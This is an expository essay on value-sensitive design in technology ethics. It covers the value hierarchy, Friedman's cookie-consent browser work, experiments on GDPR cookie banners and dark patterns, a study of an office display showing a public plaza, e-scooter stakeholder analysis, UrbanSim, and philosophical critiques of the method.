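Van de Poel (2024) explains in *Design for values* that the hierarchy has three levels. Values are at the top, norms below them state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and design requirements are at the bottom. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* gives his example of housing for hens, where the value is animal welfare, a norm is enough living space, and a requirement is 1,100 square centimetres per bird. Friedman's team did not use the hierarchy, but their work fits it well.

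The value at the top is privacy, and the designers already have to use judgement at this level. Van de Poel distinguishes three ways of understanding informational privacy. It can mean secrecy, so that others do not know things about a person. It can mean control over what one shares and with whom, which is the understanding behind informed consent. Or it can mean contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term for information flowing only where a setting's norms allow, as when patients tell their doctor things they would not tell their employer. A team that understood privacy as secrecy might simply have blocked third-party cookies, which would have made the sidebar unnecessary. Under contextual integrity, the team might have let the newspaper know what its readers read but stopped it from telling advertisers, even if readers had consented.

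The next step is to translate informed consent into a design norm. One possible norm is that users should be able to find out about a cookie and act on it without leaving what they are doing. A norm has to be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this one is. Someone with a stricter view of consent would say that the browser must get the user's agreement before storing a cookie. Researchers can test how users react to interruptions, but those tests cannot settle how much interruption is worth accepting to give users a real choice.

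The requirement at the bottom is that the sidebar show a coloured entry for every cookie. This technical requirement also involves judgement. The team marked third-party cookies in red, treating them as the ones to worry about, although a large shop can learn a great deal about a customer from its own cookies, which are marked in green. Red and green are also hard to tell apart for people with the most common form of colour blindness, so the requirement may support informed consent but reduce universal usability.

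Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what an existing feature is for. With the browsers of 1995, they would ask why the browsers accepted every cookie. Plausible answers include convenience and advertising income, neither of which has much to do with consent.

Two careful teams could start from informed consent and design different browsers, so the hierarchy is more useful for recording and criticising decisions than for deriving them. The Amsterdam Economic Board notes that working through the levels with every interest group takes a lot of labour, and suggests that a smaller group can at least document the process so that others can see how it reached its decisions.

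### What the cookie project showed

The team showed that designers can choose a moral value, use it to find faults in existing products, and build a working alternative in mainstream software. Friedman and colleagues rightly call the project a proof of concept.

Van de Poel and Kroes require both intention and an effect in use for a value to be embodied. The record clearly establishes the intention, but the effect is less certain. The team ran formative user tests to improve a design in progress, and did not compare people who used the redesigned browser with similar people who used an ordinary one. Such a comparison could have measured how many more users understood what a third-party cookie does, and whether they still looked at the sidebar after six months. No other team tackled the same problem without the method, for comparison.

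### When the law required consent

In 2009, the European Union amended its ePrivacy Directive to require websites to inform users clearly and obtain their consent before storing cookies or other information on their devices, except where the storage was strictly necessary for the service. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set a higher standard for consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", users must express it through a clear affirmative act, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

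These conditions are close to the criteria Friedman's team developed for browsers. One of those criteria, minimal distraction, resembles the statement in the GDPR's preamble that electronic requests should not be unnecessarily disruptive. But the request now came from each website instead of the browser, so people had to answer it repeatedly, and the companies that wanted consent usually designed the request.

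In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) examined a random sample of 1,000 consent notices from popular European websites in August 2018. About 28% offered no option at all and another 68% offered only a button to confirm. In 57%, the design used what researchers call dark patterns to steer visitors towards the less private choice, for example by highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance.

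*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the designs of 680 consent pop-ups from the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom. It checked three minimum conditions: that consent was explicit, that rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and that no optional boxes were ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and about a third counted actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent.

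Regulators have since acted against some of these designs. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Google was fined €150 million for a notice that showed a choice only after users had clicked through the first layer.

### Experiments on banner design

Utz and colleagues also tested how the design of a notice changes people's responses. From November 2018 to March 2019, they ran three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. The software rotated through versions of the notice, showing one to each visitor.

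In the first experiment, 14,135 visitors saw a cookie notice with the same choice to accept or decline, placed in one of six positions. At the bottom left of the screen, 37.1% of visitors responded to the notice, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The researchers think the bottom-left notice got more responses because it covered the text people were trying to read. A higher response rate may therefore include people who only want the notice out of the way, the problem that led Friedman's team to add minimal distraction as a criterion.

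The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, varied the number of choices and whether the design favoured accepting. When visitors could choose by category or company and the boxes started unticked, fewer than 0.1% allowed cookies for every purpose. According to Nouwens and colleagues' summary, ticking the boxes in advance raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%. The 0.1% and 0.16% figures would be consistent if the first covers all visitors and the second only those who responded. If so, the 83.55% also leaves out everyone who ignored the notice, though the effect would still be very large.

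The final experiment, with 32,225 visitors, compared the technical phrase "uses cookies" with "collects your data". "Uses cookies" seemed to attract more responses but made visitors less likely to allow cookies. A link to the site's privacy policy did not increase responses.

Nouwens and colleagues used a much smaller group but observed each person repeatedly. They recruited 40 people in the United States, where real European pop-ups would not interfere, and installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited in daily life. Each person answered 32 pop-ups covering eight designs, in an order balanced across participants. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding more detailed choices to the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Showing the pop-up as a banner instead of blocking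 the page made no difference to the consent rate, but participants ignored the banners three to four times as often.

In *Okay whatever*, a larger experiment on usability, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) gave 1,109 people a shopping task on a prototype website, showed each person one of 12 consent notices and then asked about their experience. They concluded that the best design for several of their objectives blocked the page until the visitor answered, listed the options directly in the notice and left a button on the screen for changing the decision later. The permanent button supports agreement by letting visitors withdraw consent, an opportunity most banners neglect. Blocking the page is harder to reconcile with minimal distraction, especially if every site does it.

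### Why these experiments are strong evidence

Researchers can test whether a clear "reject" button affects consent by assigning designs to visitors at random. Each group then has about the same proportions of cautious and careless people, and with thousands of people the remaining differences are small, so a large gap in consent must come from the design. A simple comparison of websites could not have shown this, because sites with a clear "reject" button may attract more cautious visitors, and a low consent rate would then reflect the audience as much as the design.

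Neither Utz nor Nouwens assigned each design at random, but their procedures serve nearly the same purpose. Visitors to the German site could not influence which version was next in the rotation. Nouwens and colleagues compared each participant's answers across designs, so differences between people could not explain the result. These experiments changed the features while keeping people's goals roughly constant, which is the kind of test needed for Friedman's interactional position. They clearly demonstrate that design features change what people do.

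The exact sizes of the effects are less certain. The German site was a single shop, and about 85% of its visitors normally stayed less than ten seconds. The participants in the American study were mostly students with an average age of 26, and knew they were in a study. The researchers excluded another eight people who said this had affected their answers.

Utz and colleagues studied visitors' responses without first asking for consent, which created a value tension in their own research. They argued that most people would have ignored a request to take part and that asking would have biased the results. They described the study in the site's privacy policy, discarded visitors' IP addresses after using them to create an identifier, and showed a notice about the study after 30 seconds, or sooner to anyone who answered the banner. Most visitors stayed only briefly, so many probably left without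 learning they had been part of an experiment.

### What a consent rate leaves out

If hardly anyone accepts cookies when the boxes start unticked and most people accept them when the boxes start ticked, the two rates cannot both reflect what visitors want. The experiments do not show which rate is closer. The lower one may also be misleading, since people can refuse as thoughtlessly as they accept. In the American study, participants submitted the detailed settings 124 times, and in 103 of those cases they left every option switched off, which was the default. Only 17 of the 1,280 recorded responses, or 1.3%, were consent to a particular selection of purposes or companies.

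An even older figure shows the same difficulty. In 2001 the web statistics company WebSideStory reported that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views. Users may not have minded cookies, but many had probably never heard of them, and browsers accepted cookies by default.

The Mozilla project's criteria help explain what is missing from such figures. Disclosure does not guarantee comprehension, and too much of it can make comprehension impossible. Among the sites that Nouwens and colleagues examined, those that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged almost 8,000 words, about half an hour's reading. A visitor who clicks "accept" after two seconds has had access to this information but has not read it.

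It is just as hard to tell from a click whether consent was voluntary. In a follow-up survey by Utz and colleagues, people commonly said they consented because they believed the website would not work otherwise. Only 110 people answered, so the survey cannot show how widespread this belief is, but someone who accepts for that reason raises the consent rate as much as someone who is happy to share data. Quantcast, a large supplier of consent pop-ups, reported that more than 90% of a billion users had consented, but that figure does not show how many did so voluntarily either. Nouwens and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the sites using Quantcast's pop-ups failed the study's minimum legal test.

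To find out whether consent is informed, researchers would have to ask people, soon after they click, what they think they have agreed to, and compare their answers with what the site does. They could also check whether people know how to change their minds. Nouwens and colleagues partly addressed this by showing participants a chart of their own consent choices and asking how well these fitted their ideal preferences. Even a good fit would not show that consent was informed, because someone who misunderstands tracking may be satisfied with a choice they would otherwise reject.

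### Proposed changes to the EU rules

The European Commission proposed a new ePrivacy Regulation in 2017 but abandoned it in 2025 after years of deadlock. In November 2025 it proposed different changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. These would move the rules on cookies that involve personal data into the GDPR and allow some uses without consent, such as counting a site's own visitors in aggregate. Sites that still needed consent would have to let people refuse with one click and could not ask again for six months after a refusal. Browsers would also be able to send people's choices to websites automatically, and most websites would have to respect them, with an exception for media companies. The changes could not bind websites until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text.

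The automatic signals would return part of the decision to the browser, where Friedman's team had tried to support it. Earlier attempts at this failed because websites had little reason to cooperate. Many ignored the "Do Not Track" signal, and P3P, a system that let browsers read privacy policies, never caught on even though Microsoft built it into Internet Explorer. A legal duty to respect the signal could remove that obstacle. Browser makers would still have to decide what to signal for people who never open the settings, and the German experiment suggests that this default could matter more than anything written in the notice.

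## An office screen showing a public square

In the cookie project, the people whose privacy was at stake used the browser themselves, so designers could at least ask them about it. Friedman and Kahn also studied a large office screen that shows a live view of a public square. The screen affects the privacy of people in the square who never use it and may not know it exists.

Friedman and colleagues wondered whether a screen could give the many people who work in windowless offices some of the benefits of a window. Earlier research on nature made this plausible. In 1984, for instance, Roger Ulrich found that surgical patients recovered better in rooms overlooking a few trees than in rooms facing a brick wall. The team mounted a high-definition camera on the roof of a university building and pointed it at a plaza with a fountain. In an office about 15 feet below, they covered the window with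 a 50-inch plasma screen that showed almost exactly the window's view, including everyone who walked past. The office worker is a direct stakeholder, and the passers-by are indirect stakeholders.

### What the screen did for the office worker

In *A Plasma Display Window?*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008) compared the same office with the real window, with the screen, and with the window covered. Thirty people sat in each version. They were undergraduates aged 18 to 34, according to a summary by The Center for Health Design (2015). Each participant waited for five minutes, did four tasks, such as proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, then waited again. Before each of these six activities, a researcher gave instructions, which raised the participant's heart rate slightly. The team measured how quickly the heart rate fell during the first 60 seconds of the activity,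 and filmed participants' faces to record where they looked.

Heart rates fell faster with the real window than with the covered one, and people who looked out of the real window for longer tended to recover faster. Heart rates fell no faster with the screen than with the covered window, and people who looked at the screen for longer did not recover faster. Participants looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but for less time.

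Friedman and colleagues wrote their 2006 account of the method before this analysis was complete. They reported a preliminary trend in which the real window did better than the screen when people gazed for 30 seconds or more. But they also told designers that screens in inside offices "may provide physiological benefits", which designers should weigh against the privacy of passers-by. The final heart-rate results do not support that benefit.

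The team could not assign people to the three conditions at random because installing the screen took so much work. They tested everyone with the screen in the first five weeks, everyone with the real window in the last five, and half of the covered-window group in each period. Only the real window let in daylight, which may explain part of its advantage, although variation in the amount of light had no significant effect on recovery. With 30 people in each group, the team could also have missed a small benefit from the screen.

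It is unclear why the screen failed to help. The Psychologist mentions technical limits, such as visible pixels and the lack of parallax, the shift in a view when the viewer moves. The researchers thought it more likely that participants knew the view was not real. Testing a sharper screen that adjusted the picture to the viewer's position would help decide between these explanations. The answer also matters outside offices. Boeing staff told Friedman's team that engineers might like to build airliners without passenger windows, which add to construction costs and fuel use.

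The screen did better in a field study. In *Office Window of the Future?*, Friedman, Nathan Freier and colleagues installed screens in seven inside offices of university faculty and staff and collected interviews, journal entries and emails over 16 weeks. The users valued the screens and said they felt more connected to nature and to the people around them, had a greater sense of well-being, and could think better.

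These reports are compatible with the heart-rate result, because the seven users were comparing the screen with the windowless office they had before, over several months, while the experiment measured a bodily response within a minute. The reports are weaker evidence, though, because the study had no comparison group and people who receive a large screen for their office may be inclined to praise it. In Mongabay's *Replacing natural experiences with technology hurts humans and the natural world* (2009), Kahn says that "if we compare it to no nature, technological nature works pretty well", but that real nature seems to provide more benefits. The field study fits the first part of that statement, but the heart-rate experiment does not, since the screen did no better there than a curtain.

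### Asking the people in the plaza

In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) studied the people shown on the screen. They recruited 750 passers-by at a card table in the plaza for a short survey. In the survey, they told participants that a camera was pointing at the fountain, that a screen in someone's office was showing the picture live, and that viewers could recognise faces and gestures.

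Just over half of those surveyed (53%) were surprised. Most did not seem upset, since 85% chose at least one neutral description of their feelings, such as "so what?", while 28% chose a negative one, such as "worried". When they were then asked directly about privacy, 22% said the display violated theirs.

The survey next listed seven places where the picture might appear and asked whether each was "all right" or "not all right". The team also asked 120 people the same questions in longer interviews. Thirty were in the plaza, 30 were in the office with the screen, and 60 were in the office with the real or covered window and had to imagine the screen. The table gives the percentages of people surveyed in the plaza and people interviewed in front of the screen who answered "not all right".

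| Where the picture appears | Men in the plaza | Women in the plaza | Men at the screen | Women at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 19 | 28 | 0 | 27 |
| Office without a window, same building | 21 | 35 | 0 | 27 |
| One apartment half a mile away | 37 | 59 | 0 | 53 |
| One apartment in Tokyo | 35 | 57 | 0 | 53 |
| Thousands of local homes | 32 | 52 | 7 | 47 |
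| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 34 | 55 | 7 | 40 |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 33 | 54 | 0 | 47 |

In the plaza, women objected more often than men in all seven cases. Most people (61%) gave the same answer throughout. Those who varied their answers objected more to viewing outside the building than inside it, but they did not object more when the audience was larger. 80% of them objected to viewing in a single nearby apartment, and only 66% to viewing in thousands of local homes.

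The interviews help explain this odd result. One person found a viewer in Tokyo less "creepy" than one in the nearby apartment, because the Tokyo viewer could not come to the plaza. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that with thousands watching, someone might send help in an emergency. For at least some people, then, worry about privacy was partly worry about physical safety, and a designer who limited the number of viewers to protect them could increase that worry.

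People's role significantly affected men's answers but not women's. None of the 15 men at the screen objected to the nearby apartment, compared with 21% of the men interviewed in the plaza. Men who sat in the same office and only imagined the screen objected about as much as men in the plaza, or more. Of those with the real window, 40% objected, as did 47% of those with the covered one. So having the screen in front of them apparently made men less concerned. Friedman and colleagues think that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and bring that concern to whatever role they are in. This is plausible, but each office group had only 15 men and 15 women, nearly all aged 18 to 25, and one person's answer could shift a percentage by about seven points.

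The wording of the questions also affected the results. In the interviews, between 53% and 93% of each group objected when the interviewer asked about recording the video as well as showing it. In the survey, 28% of the 250 people given a version in which the camera was recording saw a violation of privacy, compared with 22% of the 250 given a version in which it was not. People seem to mind recording much more when someone has just contrasted it with only showing the video. Friedman and colleagues accept that their questions directed attention to privacy and that their figures may be an upper bound.

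Their conclusion that most people want some privacy in public should be read with similar care. It is based partly on the 55% of survey respondents who objected to at least one of the seven cases, most of them hypothetical. Only about a quarter objected to a screen in the same building.

### What a study of users would have missed

A study of users alone would still have revealed a privacy problem with the screen, because the seven office workers in the field study and many women at the laboratory screen worried about the people they could see. But it would not have shown that half the people in the plaza would be surprised to learn of the camera. Interviews with only the men at the screen would have found almost no objection to showing the picture anywhere.

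Among the 165 passers-by who saw a violation of privacy, 36% (about 8% of everyone surveyed) said that it would remain one even if a big sign announced the camera. A cheap sign might therefore satisfy most of the people who complained. By the cookie project's criteria, however, a sign provides disclosure without a real opportunity to decline, at least for a student whose only convenient route to class crosses the plaza. Some interviewees noticed this, including one who said that a sign would not be enough and wanted people to opt in.

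Interviewees who objected cited informed consent more often than privacy itself. Others pointed out that a person in the plaza can look back at someone standing at a window but not at someone watching a screen. A designer who had heard only from office workers might easily have missed this, because the screen looks so much like a window from inside.

By asking about indirect stakeholders, Friedman and colleagues got a much better description of the tension between the office worker's well-being and the privacy of passers-by. Their studies did not resolve it. They did not test an altered display, such as one that blurred faces, or ask whether a recorded landscape without people would have pleased the office workers just as much.

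### Deciding who is affected

Passers-by were easy to identify because the camera was pointing at them. Other groups that might be affected are less obvious. An employer who can buy screens may see less reason to give staff real windows, which would affect people who have never been near the plaza. Friedman and colleagues even mention future generations. The University of Washington's *Glossary* limits the analysis to those who "might reasonably be affected", but designers must still decide what is reasonable.

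Under the method's rule of thumb, strongly affected people and large groups come first. The hundreds of students who cross the plaza every day would count as a large group. A student hiding from a violent former partner would count as strongly affected, even if she were the only one. The rule works reasonably well for shortening the list; for example, it would let the team set aside a tourist who visits once.

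But designers must still decide how to weigh the one student against the hundreds, and they must know how strongly a system affects people before studying them. A team that had judged the seven cases at a desk would probably have ranked having millions of viewers as worse than having one, but many of the passers-by disagreed. The choice of groups matters too, since a team that treated "passers-by" as a single group would have missed the difference between women and men. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, among others, has criticised the method for not making clear how to identify stakeholders.

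### Electric scooters in Melbourne

In *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026) tried to make these decisions more systematic. They studied shared electric scooters in Melbourne, which riders find and unlock with a phone app and can leave almost anywhere. Pedestrians have to negotiate space on the pavement with the riders, whereas the people in the plaza never met those watching them.

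The team first used research papers, local news, policy documents and accident reports to list everyone the scooters might affect. They then used three months of trip data to rank these groups. They counted how many trips started or ended within 10 metres of footpaths and cycle lanes, or within 60 metres of places such as offices and homes, and modelled which features of an area predicted heavy use. Most trips started and ended close to footpaths and, to a lesser extent, cycle lanes, so the team ranked pedestrians and cyclists highest. They ranked public transport operators and local businesses lower. The order might differ in some American cities, because commuters there use scooters to reach stations.

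Kegalle and colleagues then interviewed 23 people: six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and one employee of a scooter company. Pedestrians complained of scooters lying across their path at night, while riders liked being able to stop at their destination. Cyclists could not tell when a scooter was about to turn, and riders said taking a hand off the handlebar to signal made them unstable. The researchers proposed built-in turn indicators, marked parking areas and software that warns riders who stray onto footpaths, but they have not built or tested any of these.

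Other people can check their ranking and repeat it in another city, but it measures how often people are near scooters, which is a rough guide to how much the scooters affect them. Almost any point in a city centre is close to a footpath, so pedestrians were likely to rank near the top whatever riders did. The trip records contained only where each journey started and ended, so they could not show where riders and cyclists shared a lane. Councils received priority because they can regulate the scooters, a reason that is not part of the rule of thumb.

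Trip data are most useful for finding large groups whom a system affects somewhat, and much less useful for finding the few people it affects strongly. A scooter lying on the pavement annoys most pedestrians, but it can injure a blind person or force a wheelchair user into the road. A measure of who is near the scooters would also miss people who have stopped going to the city centre because of them. The team recruited the six pedestrians it interviewed through flyers and social media, and all six were between 18 and 34. To find the people at greatest risk, designers would do better to start with injury records and disability organisations, even if the trip data ranked those people near the bottom.

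## UrbanSim and the question of whose values count

Once designers have identified the people a system affects, they must still decide what to do when those people want different things. Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and colleagues expected such disagreement from the start when they developed UrbanSim, a computer simulation of how cities grow. They built it to inform public decisions about land use and transport, which local people often contest fiercely.

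These decisions are hard to judge because land use and transport affect each other. If a region builds a motorway into the countryside, the land beside it becomes easier to reach and developers build houses there. The new residents then drive to work and fill the road, so a traffic forecast that left out the houses would overstate the motorway's benefits. UrbanSim simulates both land use and transport over 20 years or more. A planner describes a scenario, which is a package of policies and investments such as a railway line, a tax change or a limit on how far the city may spread. The program simulates how households, businesses and property developers respond, and projects where people will live and work, how they will travel and what resources they will use. The planner can then run a different scenario and compare the two.

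Planners and modellers are direct stakeholders in UrbanSim, and everyone else in the region is an indirect one. Friedman and colleagues expected them to care about affordable housing, short commutes, open space, property rights, room for businesses to expand, the movement of freight, environmental justice and minimal government, among other things. Many of these conflict. A limit on urban growth protects open space, but it stops a farmer whose land lies outside it from selling to a housebuilder.

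### Supported values and stakeholder values

The team committed to explicitly supporting three moral values. Fairness meant mainly freedom from bias, so the simulation should not discriminate against any group of stakeholders or favour one policy or means of transport over another. Accountability meant that, as far as possible, people should be able to check that the simulation reflected their values, judge its validity and decide how much to trust its output. Democracy meant supporting the democratic process in planning, so the team concluded that the model should not favour or rule out any stakeholder values in advance.

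The team left the remaining values to the stakeholders and gave them indicators to help them pursue those values. An indicator is a figure that summarises one aspect of a simulated future, such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year, how segregated poor households are from others, or the split of journeys between cars and public transport. A web page grouped the indicators under economic, environmental and social headings, and users selected the ones that mattered to them. A conservationist and a housebuilder could therefore look at different results from the same scenario.

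This plan required UrbanSim to simulate walking, for example, which took a finer grid than simulating car traffic. A traffic simulation can divide a region into fairly large zones because most drives cross from one zone to another, but it would miss a walk to the corner shop, which may start and finish inside a single zone. The UrbanSim model of Eugene and Springfield, two neighbouring cities in Oregon, therefore used cells 150 metres square. Fairness and democracy, two of the supported values, required this extra work. Ignoring walking would have unfairly privileged the car, and it would have been undemocratic to leave the many people who wanted walkable neighbourhoods without an answer.

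The team could not foresee every value people would raise, so it made the program easy to extend. The simulation wrote its results to a database, and programmers could add an indicator by writing a new query without changing the models. To be accountable, the team published the source code, bug reports and its plans. A physical traffic light in the laboratory turned red when a new version of the software failed a test, and a copy on the project's public website showed the same colour. Few residents can read simulation code, so this openness probably helps them mainly through experts who check the model on their behalf, including experts working for the other side in a dispute.

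People could use UrbanSim to pursue only those values for which someone had built an indicator. In *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (2008), Friedman, Borning and colleagues describe inviting three organisations from Washington State to present their own views of which indicators mattered. Northwest Environment Watch, an environmental group, concentrated on sprawl and chose population density and the share of people living in compact neighbourhoods. The Washington Association of Realtors started from principles such as a strong economy and plenty of housing. King County's benchmark programme tracked land use, economics, affordable housing, transport and the environment, but its pages could link to UrbanSim indicators only for land use, because the system did not yet have indicators for the other four. This made land use easier to look up than affordable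 housing, though the designers had not meant to rank one above the other.

The 2008 design separated the organisations' advocacy from the technical descriptions of the indicators, as a newspaper separates opinion from news. Friedman and colleagues did not assume that any description is entirely neutral. They compared their design with Washington State's voter pamphlet, which prints an official description of each ballot measure next to arguments for and against it. They noted that people often sue over the official title.

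### What the Eugene-Springfield test measured

To test the model, the team started it with data from 1980, ran it to 1994 and compared the output with what had happened in the two cities. Predicted and actual job densities had a correlation of 0.917 within a radius of one cell. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly from place to place. The one-cell radius makes the test somewhat more lenient, since a model can score well even if it puts jobs in a neighboring cell.

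The result is good but probably less impressive than it sounds. Many workplaces stay put for decades, so a forecast that copied the 1980 map might also have scored well, and Friedman and colleagues do not report how one would have done. Planners also want to know how the future would differ with and without a new railway, but they can observe only one of the two outcomes.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that the system was fair. A model could predict job locations accurately but leave out buses, so bus passengers could not use it to assess a plan. High accuracy across a region can also hide large errors in a few poor neighbourhoods. Where landlords have long turned away Black tenants, a model may have to reproduce the resulting segregation to predict well, but that does not make it fair to plan as if segregation will continue.

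Accuracy matters even less to democracy, which depends on who chooses the scenarios, who can use the results and whether officials take notice of them. Friedman and colleagues accept that UrbanSim does not ensure democratic decisions, but they do not think it is neutral towards them either. The test is most relevant to accountability, because people expected to judge a model's validity need to know how it performed.

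Planning agencies took up the system. By 2008, according to Friedman and colleagues, it was in operational use in Houston, and agencies in Salt Lake City and the Puget Sound region around Seattle were moving towards operational use. The team had also worked with agencies in Detroit, Eugene, Honolulu and San Francisco, and there had been research or pilot projects in Paris, Tel Aviv, Melbourne and elsewhere. This record shows that planners found the software useful enough to try, but not that any council decided differently because of it or that residents gained influence. The three organisations' pages were a prototype, which the team tried out with politically engaged citizens before the system was ready for wide public use.

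### By what authority?

The team had to justify supporting fairness, accountability and democracy explicitly while leaving sustainability to the stakeholders. One reason is that people who disagree about sustainability can all want a fair hearing. Another is that opponents of a plan will dismiss the model's results if they think the model is rigged, so the designers wanted a system whose use all sides could regard as legitimate.

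These reasons are sensible, but people can still dispute the three values. Someone who believes that climate change requires far fewer cars may see equal treatment of cars and buses as a bias towards the status quo. A landowner may think that a majority has no right to vote on what happens to private land. Both are stakeholders whose beliefs conflict with the system's basic commitments.

Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, examined the published accounts of UrbanSim and found that, during the conceptual investigation, the design team itself chose which values the software would support. Stakeholders could comment on the design in user tests, but the tests did not cover the moral values the team was building in. Residents could reflect on their own values mainly after the system was in use. Yetim considers UrbanSim a good example of public deliberation if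 the city plan is the product and the software is a tool for designing it, but a much weaker example if the software itself is the product.

In the 2008 work with the three organisations, Friedman and colleagues shared some control. They considered it impractical to design the whole simulation with every stakeholder as an equal partner. They gave each organisation the final say over its own pages and a weaker, advisory role in deciding which indicators to build next. The organisations could influence what the system measured and how people read the results, but not which values it was designed to support.

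### Preferences and moral values

Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that value-sensitive design is flawed as a method because it does not commit to an ethical theory. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, quote her objection that it therefore has no way of "distinguishing genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". A team that treats stakeholders' answers as a guide to what it ought to build draws a moral conclusion from a fact without an argument, which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy.

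Suppose that most homeowners in a suburb want to keep blocks of flats out, and describe this as protecting the character of the neighbourhood. UrbanSim's designers could easily add an indicator of neighbourhood character. Some of the homeowners may care about old buildings and others about keeping poorer people away, but the indicator would serve both groups equally well. Manders-Huits argues that designers need some basis for treating these motives differently, and that a survey cannot provide one, however many people answer it.

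Friedman and colleagues warn against the fallacy themselves, but they have a stronger reply. In a 2003 chapter that Yetim quotes, Friedman and Kahn say that the moral values on their list have a standing "independent of whether a particular person or a group upholds such values". If so, the method distinguishes fairness from a whim. The UrbanSim team followed this approach, since it did not vote on whether to be fair. But an ethical theory is still needed to explain what gives fairness this standing and what fairness requires when people disagree about it.

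The objection has lasted, and *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, which is about assistive technology for older people, repeats it as the main limitation of value-sensitive design.

### The ready-made list

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009), in *Values as Lived Experience*, worried about how the method's list of 13 values influences the people who use it. They wrote that projects had used the method for "refining system design around a set of preconceived values" instead of finding out what people in a particular place cared about. They also complained that the method offered no guidance on which research techniques to use, and that starting with concepts favoured values the team already knew. They wanted stricter requirements for how researchers investigate values, with more freedom in which values they consider.

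They illustrated the alternative with three case studies based on photo elicitation, an interview technique in which people talk about photographs, often ones they took themselves. A researcher might ask someone to photograph the things that matter at home and then ask about each picture. Because participants choose what to photograph, they can raise concerns that the research team would not have thought to ask about.

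The developers reply that the list is only a prompt and that projects need not start with concepts. Their own projects give this reply some support. Freight mobility is not among the 13 values, but UrbanSim's team recognised it as something stakeholders might care about. In the study of the office screen, passers-by objected that they could not look back at the person watching them, a concern that is also missing from the list. But a prompt can still influence people who know it is incomplete. To measure that influence, researchers would need one team to study a group of people with the list and another to study similar people without it. Case studies of photo elicitation do not provide that comparison.

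Yetim adds that discovering local values is not enough. Fieldwork at the start of a project records what some people thought at the time, and their views may change once they have lived with the technology. The team also has to decide what to do when local values conflict.

Friedman and Borning took the criticism seriously enough to teach it. A 2009 University of Washington class handout, *Limitations, Gaps and Critiques of Value Sensitive Design*, assigned the paper by Le Dantec and colleagues and asked students to list what the method was missing or got wrong.

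### Universal values and the researchers' voice

Three years later Borning, who had helped build UrbanSim and co-written the 2006 account that presented it as a model case, published criticisms of his own. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) argued that the method claimed too much in several respects and that this discouraged people from adopting it. They recommended that its developers moderate their position on universal values, put lists of values in context, let participants speak more in published studies, and make clearer who the researchers were and what they thought. Borning remained involved with the method and later helped write the 2017 survey of its techniques.

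Friedman and colleagues make a narrower claim about universal values than critics sometimes suggest. They say that people everywhere hold certain values, but that these take different forms in different cultures. They give the example of Inuit families, whose customs protect some privacy inside an igloo without separate rooms. A value looks more universal when it is described abstractly than when it is tied to particular actions. They present universality as an empirical claim, drawn from psychology and anthropology, and apply it only to some values.

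In principle, that answers the charge that they impose one culture's values on everyone, but a value described abstractly enough for every culture to share gives designers little guidance. The team behind the office screen could not have predicted whether students in Seattle would object to a camera over a fountain just from knowing that all peoples want some privacy.

Jacobs and Huldtgren think the reply misses the point. They leave open whether some values are universal, because even if everyone on Earth held a value, it would not follow that they should hold it, or that it should take priority over a conflicting value. Friedman and colleagues make their claim more modest by calling it empirical, but they also make it less useful for justifying a design. The developers of value-sensitive design have since retreated somewhat. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*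 traces their position from a vague openness to universal values in the early 2000s, through a firm claim that some values are universal, to the 2019 book, in which Friedman and Hendry decline to give a definitive answer.

UrbanSim illustrates the complaint about the researchers' voice. The 2006 account describes what "Borning et al." decided, as if someone other than its authors had decided it, and does not say what any of them thought about cars, suburbs or property rights. This is ordinary academic style, but it can make a choice look like a finding. Borning and Muller's remedy is for a team to state its own views, which it can do in a paragraph. The project distinguished only between supported values and stakeholder values, while *About VSD* now lists the designers' own values as a separate category. Disclosing those values helps readers spot a bias, but it does not give the designers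 authority to choose.

### Adding an ethical theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren want teams to name an ethical theory at the start of a project and keep to it. They consider three kinds. A team could apply a general principle, such as the utilitarian principle of producing the most well-being, but such principles are often too abstract to settle a particular case. It could compare its case with others on which people already agree, but then it needs a rule for deciding which similarities count. Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer mid-level theories, which consist of several principles for a particular field. The best-known example is the set of principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medical ethics, which includes respect for a patient's autonomy.

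A mid-level principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. To apply it, a team has to specify who must do what, for whom, where and how. "Treat residents fairly" might become "report travel times separately for households without a car". Jacobs and Huldtgren argue that people who disagree about the foundations of ethics often agree on principles at this level, which helps when engineers, planners and philosophers have to work together. They also require that a theory explain and justify its demands and be simple enough for a team without specialist training to use.

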